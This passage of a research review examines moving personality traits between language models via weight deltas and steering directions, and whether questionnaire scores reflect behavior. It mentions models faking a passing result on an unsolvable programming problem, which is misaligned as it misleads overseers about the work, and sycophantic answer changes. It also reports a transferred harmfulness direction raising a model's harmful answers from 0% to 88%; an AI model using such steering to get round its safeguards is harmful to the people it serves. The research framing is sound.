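The transferred directions worked about as well as the target model's own. When the researchers steered Qwen2 toward happiness, an automatic rater's score rose from 3.82 to 7.66 out of 10 with a direction from Llama 3.1, and to 7.04 with Qwen2's own direction. A harmfulness direction from Llama 3.1 raised Qwen2's share of harmful answers from 0% to 88%, the same as Qwen2's own direction did. Neither the transferred directions nor the models' own did more than barely change sycophancy in any model.

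These results are less surprising than they look. For seven of the eleven concepts, the source direction is an average difference between activations on contrasting texts, and the researchers learned $T$ from texts about the same concept. If there are fewer texts than numbers in an activation (4,096 for Llama 3.1), least squares can fit them all exactly. The transferred direction must then equal the one the target's own activations would give. A map learned from texts about another concept is a better test, and Huang and colleagues report that such maps also worked. They also report that directions from a Qwen model with half a billion weights could steer one with 7 billion.

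The matrix $T$ translates activations, which are lists of numbers, whereas a delta consists of matrices that turn one list into another. Huang and colleagues' method therefore carries over the push $v$ but not the pattern $k$ that determines when to apply it. The target's weights stay the same, so someone has to add $v$ every time the model generates text. A developer could make $v$ permanent by storing it as a constant in a layer, but it would still push the same way on every input. That may be enough for a cheerful tone, though probably not for a trait that should show differently at a party and at a funeral.

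### What realignment implies for the two views

With 100 images, BiCo recovered 57% of the gain from direct fine-tuning, and with 20 images per class it recovered 68%. Plain addition had lowered accuracy between the same models, so mismatched coordinates must have been a large part of why it failed. This is evidence against the strongest form of the fit view, in which a delta has no counterpart outside the weights it came from, but it is consistent with a more moderate form, in which a delta works wherever someone can find the corresponding parts.

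The remaining third is harder to interpret. The translation may be imperfect, since accuracy was still rising with more examples, from 75.5% with one image per class to 80.0% with five and 83.0% with twenty. The models may also recognize images somewhat differently, so even a perfect translation would leave a gap.

*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) provides direct evidence of such differences for personas. It compares how personas change different models' answers to the same questions. After one rescaling, the effects measured in one model explained a median of 47% of the effects in another (range 38% to 70%). The comparison uses answers rather than weights, so mismatched coordinates can't account for the unexplained part. The 70% was for predicting Llama 3.1's effects from those of Tülu, which has the same pretrained base.

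The disposition view therefore looks partly right across families. Separately trained models seem to share something that corresponds to a persona, but each expresses it differently. A transferred extraversion delta might make Qwen more outgoing, but not in the same way as Llama, or as Qwen would be after its own training on the same dialogues.

Sun and colleagues have already trained deltas for the same traits on Llama and Qwen, so a direct test would need little new training. An experimenter could translate the Llama extraversion delta with BiCo, add it to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and compare the BFI score with the score from Qwen's own delta. The test would also need two controls, a random delta translated with the same maps and a few steps of ordinary training on the calibration dialogues.

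### The cost of training the trait again

The main alternative to all of these methods is to train a new delta on the target model, which takes little compute. Sun and colleagues needed about 40 minutes on two A100 graphics processors for each trait, or 1.3 processor-hours, and about 13 processor-hours for all ten deltas. A 70B model has almost nine times as many weights as the model they used, so the same training would take roughly 12 processor-hours per trait, as well as more processors to hold the model. The new delta would fit its model from the start, so nobody would have to estimate how much of its effect was lost in the transfer.

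Transport makes more sense when the training data are gone or private, but GradFix and BiCo both need labelled examples of the behavior. A developer could write a hundred new ones, which is much easier than writing 10,000. TransFusion needs no labelled examples, and its matching has to be done only once for each pair of models, however many deltas someone wants to move, but it produces the smallest gains.

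Plain addition is worth trying first on a close successor, such as Llama 3.1 after 3.0, because it takes minutes and a BFI interview will show whether it worked. A developer who is moving from Llama to Qwen and still has the dialogues should train the trait again.

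## Whether the tests show a trait or a way of answering

A BFI interview shows whether a delta changed what a model writes about itself. Someone who wants an outgoing or honest model usually wants it to act that way too, and the interview doesn't test that.

### What the interview and the word counts measure

Sun and colleagues ask each model to imagine being a real person, and their 44 questions often name the trait they measure.

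Ten people checked 400 of GPT-4o's ratings after a workshop where they took the inventory and went over the definition of each trait. Their scores correlated at 0.85 with each other and at 0.92 with GPT-4o's. If the raters differed only by random error, even a perfect judge would correlate with each of them at about 0.92, the square root of 0.85. GPT-4o therefore seems to rate these answers about as well as anyone could. But the task is easy, since an answer like "I am a social butterfly" is plainly extraverted.

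Sun and colleagues report no separate check of Korean or Chinese answers. The published prompt for the judge, GPT-4o, describes the conversations as being in English. The researchers may have changed it for the other languages, but the 0.92 is only known to apply to English.

Their other measure is a word count. They asked each model to describe itself in 300 words and ran the text through LIWC-22, a program that counts words in categories such as positive tone and tentativeness. They chose five categories for each trait, rescaled each one to run from 0 to 1, and took the average:

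$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{c=1}^{5}\frac{x_c-L_c}{H_c-L_c}$$

Here $x_c$ is the count for category $c$, and $L_c$ and $H_c$ are its lowest and highest values. As printed, the formula adds every category, including some that should count against the trait, such as negative emotion in the agreeableness score. An unreported step may have reversed these categories. Tentative and confident words also count toward both extraversion and neuroticism, so those two scores can't be fully separate.

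The word counts come from self-introductions, which are still self-descriptions, though Sun and colleagues treat them as evidence of "behaviorally expressed" personality. Their advantage is that the question doesn't mention the trait. When Sun and colleagues set all five traits at once in Llama, prompts did better than deltas with DaRE in the interview, but the two were about equal on word counts, with correlations of 0.29 and 0.30. Prompts may have led in the interview because telling a model to be outgoing practically gives it the answer to a question about being outgoing. In Qwen, however, prompts led on both measures. The word counts cover only the source models, so the published trait scores for descendants all come from the interview.

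### How a score can change without a lasting trait

Telling the model to be a real person makes the interview a role-play. A delta might change only the kind of person the model plays and have no effect when, for example, the model helps someone plan a trip. Sun and colleagues don't report any interviews without this instruction.

The delta may also carry the tone of the training dialogues. The ten deltas had cosine similarities above 0.3 with one another, which suggests that much of each delta concerns conversation in general. Adding any of them to a descendant would then transfer this shared part along with the trait.

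Sun and colleagues' subtraction experiment roughly shows how much the shared part can change a score. If the high and low deltas differ only in the direction of the trait, and the effects add, the shared part's effect is the average of the two falls in score, and the trait's effect is half the difference between them.

| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
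|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall after subtracting high delta | 1.96 | 0.89 | 1.45 | 1.64 | 1.27 |
| Fall after subtracting low delta | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Due to the shared part | 1.38 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 1.14 | 1.05 |
| Due to the trait | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.22 |

On this estimate, the shared part accounts for more of the change than the trait does in all five cases. The disclaimers in the models' answers are a likely reason. On GPT-4o's scale, 1 means the trait is absent, so a model that denies having feelings can look introverted, careless and calm at once.

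Adding a delta could have the opposite effect. By the same calculation, the shared part accounts for 0.42 of the 1.68 points that the high-extraversion delta added, and 0.72 of the 1.81 points for neuroticism. The estimate is rough, because the shared part comes out negative for the other three traits, two of which had little room to rise. Still, a descendant that often describes itself as an AI could score higher after any delta that makes it chat like a person. This might partly explain why the Chinese model, which started below the source on every trait, responded much more to high deltas than to low ones.

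GPT-4o may also score other languages differently. For example, Korean verb endings mark politeness, which GPT-4o could score as agreeableness. If this raised every Korean score equally, it would cancel out, because retention compares changes in score. But if GPT-4o gave Korean answers scores closer to the middle of the scale, the delta would appear weaker in the Korean model even if it was not.

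### Questionnaire answers and behavior

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared the questionnaire answers of 12 chat models with their behavior. The models included Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on which Sun and colleagues trained their second set of deltas. Each model took the BFI and a self-control questionnaire, then did tasks adapted from psychology. One task was a card game in which the model decided how many cards to turn over, with good cards earning points and bad ones losing them. Other tasks measured implicit bias, whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy, and whether it changed its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed.

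About 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with 50% by chance. Only the largest Qwen model was clearly above chance, with 82% of its links in the expected direction. Prompts changed the models' test answers much more than their behavior. Telling models to be agreeable greatly raised their agreeableness scores but had a weak and inconsistent effect on how often they gave in to the user.

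Even if models had stable personalities, a broad questionnaire would predict their behavior only weakly. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) cites research in which people's self-reports correlated with their behavior at only about 0 to 0.20. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether the questionnaire was the problem by asking 11 models about the specific behavior in each task, such as how carefully they intended to play the card game.

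When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the models' answers predicted their behavior about as well as people's answers do. The average correlation was 0.40 across the card game, honesty and sycophancy. Big Five scores still predicted nothing, with only 3 of 88 correlations significant and two of those in the wrong direction. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the correlation for honesty fell from 0.67 to 0.53, but for sycophancy it fell from 0.47 to −0.07. Nine of the 11 models no longer showed a reliable positive link overall. Much of the original agreement evidently depended on the model having its own answers in the same conversation.

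Another possibility is that traits designed for people don't suit chatbots. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) presents 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers. The 25 models answered consistently, but their self-descriptions had an average correlation of only 0.09 with 151 people's ratings of their replies to ordinary requests. For caution, the behavior that people rated most reliably, the correlation was −0.14.

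Contreras also had three AI judges rate the replies. Their ratings correlated with people's at 0.51 on average. Sun and colleagues found 0.92 in the BFI interview, but they compared single answers, while Contreras compared whole models. On the factor for how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. The difference was barely significant, but if it holds up, AI judges can make self-descriptions look more accurate than people would find them.

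### Training that changes choices

Most of these results come from models not trained to have a trait. In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that such training can change decisions. They trained versions of four models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to prefer either "Thinking" or "Feeling", a Myers-Briggs distinction between relying on logic and relying on personal values. They then tested the versions without any role instruction.

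In a movie recommendation task, the Feeling version of Llama 3.2 3B responded with a further question 74.8% of the time, compared with 5.9% for the Thinking version. In Llama 3.1 8B, stating the expected payoff of each gamble changed 82.5% of the Thinking version's choices and 50.0% of the Feeling version's. A loss of ability probably doesn't explain these differences, because 22 of 24 scores on reading, science and maths tests changed by less than 1.2 percentage points.

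The effects often persisted under a prompt asking for the opposite preference. In 73.9% of 138 comparisons, the trained version still differed from the original model in the same direction, though sometimes by much less. One task offered a choice between two machines, one of which the model had less information about. The original Llama 3.2 3B chose the less familiar machine 74.3% of the time, and the Feeling version chose it 31.3% of the time. With a Thinking prompt, the Feeling version chose it 66.3% of the time.

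These results also suggest that a questionnaire can rank methods in the wrong order. Prompts changed questionnaire answers more than training did in all three models tested with both methods. But in the machine task, a Thinking prompt raised the original model's figure only to 78.6%, while Thinking training raised it to 84.2%. The weak effect of persona prompts on behavior is therefore not a good reason to expect trait deltas to have a weak effect too.

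It is less clear that the new behavior shows the intended trait. A preference for unfamiliar machines has no obvious connection to logic, and the training may have taught simpler habits. When Liu and colleagues asked what indirect replies meant, the Feeling version of Llama 3.2 3B answered "unclear" 72.4% of the time and the Thinking version 2.7%. They didn't add any of these weight changes to a descendant.

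Experiments that change a model's activations provide more evidence that a trait can affect choices. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, strengthened or weakened one internal feature for each Big Five trait in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The proportion of extraverted choices in everyday dilemmas was 44.6% before the change, 66.1% with the feature strengthened and 39.7% with it weakened. At least 94% of the answers remained usable. Openness hardly changed, staying between 51.6% and 54.4%. Strengthening extraversion also improved the model's results on tests of expressive skill and worsened them on tests of managing details. The experiments covered only English and one model.

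Krabbe and Shi (2026), in *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?*, got a less encouraging result. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct on forum posts and dialogues labelled with Myers-Briggs types. Each model then wrote 225 dialogues between characters with assigned personalities, who discussed a team meeting, organized disaster relief or argued about masks in a supermarket. Three AI judges tried to identify the personalities.

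The judges did worse on dialogues from the fine-tuned models. Their accuracy at telling introverts from extraverts fell from 59.6% to about 45% for Ministral and from 53.3% to about 44% for Qwen. But the judges often disagreed with each other. On one of the four Myers-Briggs dimensions, their agreement was between 0.02 and 0.16 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The prompt also told each model which personality to play, so the study tests whether fine-tuning improves acting and provides little evidence about whether a trained-in trait lasts. It does show how unreliable AI judges can be when they infer personality from a conversation.

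Sun and colleagues have some evidence that a delta does more than change tone. With the low-conscientiousness delta, the Voldemort character rejected planning, though only in answer to a BFI question. The image test is stronger evidence because the question didn't mention personality and people compared the answers. However, in the published example for neuroticism, the high and low versions both describe a room as full of melancholy and foreboding.

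The interview is also practical because its forty-four questions take little compute to run, and asking every model the same questions allows a first comparison between descendants.

### Why values need a harder test

A cheerful tone is part of what people mean by extraversion, but a model can sound honest without being honest. A model that values honesty should tell the truth even when a lie would help it complete its task. To test a value delta, experimenters therefore need choices in which acting on the value means giving something up. Han and colleagues suggest adding a questionnaire about values, since values can't be reduced to traits, but its answers would also need to be checked against behavior.

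Models' advice already shows how far their stated and actual preferences can differ. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) turned questionnaire statements into 2,262 everyday dilemmas with two possible actions, and had three people check each one. They compared 25 models' advice with the models' own ratings, using only dilemmas on which people were divided. Every model rated itself in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. Advice is a fairly easy test of a value, because the user bears the consequences rather than the model.

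*Interpolative Decoding* (2025) uses the dictator game, in which a model has $100 and decides how much to give an anonymous coworker. This comes closer to a costly choice, but the money is imaginary and the model may just be reproducing the expected answer to a famous game. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests rewording economic games without changing the payoffs as a partial remedy. A generosity delta that worked with only one wording would not have made the model much more generous.

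Failing at a task might be a more realistic downside. To test an honesty delta, experimenters could give a model an unsolvable programming problem and see whether it admits failure or fakes a passing result.

### A sufficient test of transfer

A sufficient test for extraversion in Korean would use the source model and the Korean model as released, with no dilution. It would compare each model with no delta, the high delta, the low delta and a control delta, all at the same coefficient. To make the control, experimenters would train the source model on the same 10,000 social scenes, but with replies not steered toward any trait, and scale the resulting delta to the length of the others. If the control made a model as outgoing as the high delta did, the effect would come from dialogue style. Averaging the ten existing deltas would give a rough control without training, because the opposite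 traits should largely cancel.

The tasks should not mention personality or ask the model to be a person. For example, a user might ask for help choosing between a party and a quiet trip. The model might also join a group chat, where experimenters count how often it starts a topic or draws someone else in. Each task should begin a new conversation and come in several wordings. Experimenters should also repeat the tasks after instructing the model to be reserved, and check that the deltas haven't damaged its general ability.

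Native speakers should rate the replies in each language without knowing which delta a model received, and some bilingual raters should score both languages to put the ratings on one scale. GPT-4o could do some of the rating once its scores match the human raters' scores in each language.

Behavior needs more ratings than interview answers do, because people agree less about it. Contreras had a median of 37 ratings per model, which gave reliabilities between 0.31 and 0.62. By the standard formula, raising a reliability of 0.5 to 0.8 takes four times as many ratings, or about 150 per model. Testing eight model versions in two languages would therefore take roughly 2,400 ratings, compared with the 906 that Contreras collected.

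The trait would count as transferred if Korean speakers judged that the Korean model acted more outgoing with the high delta than with the control, and less outgoing with the low delta than with the control.
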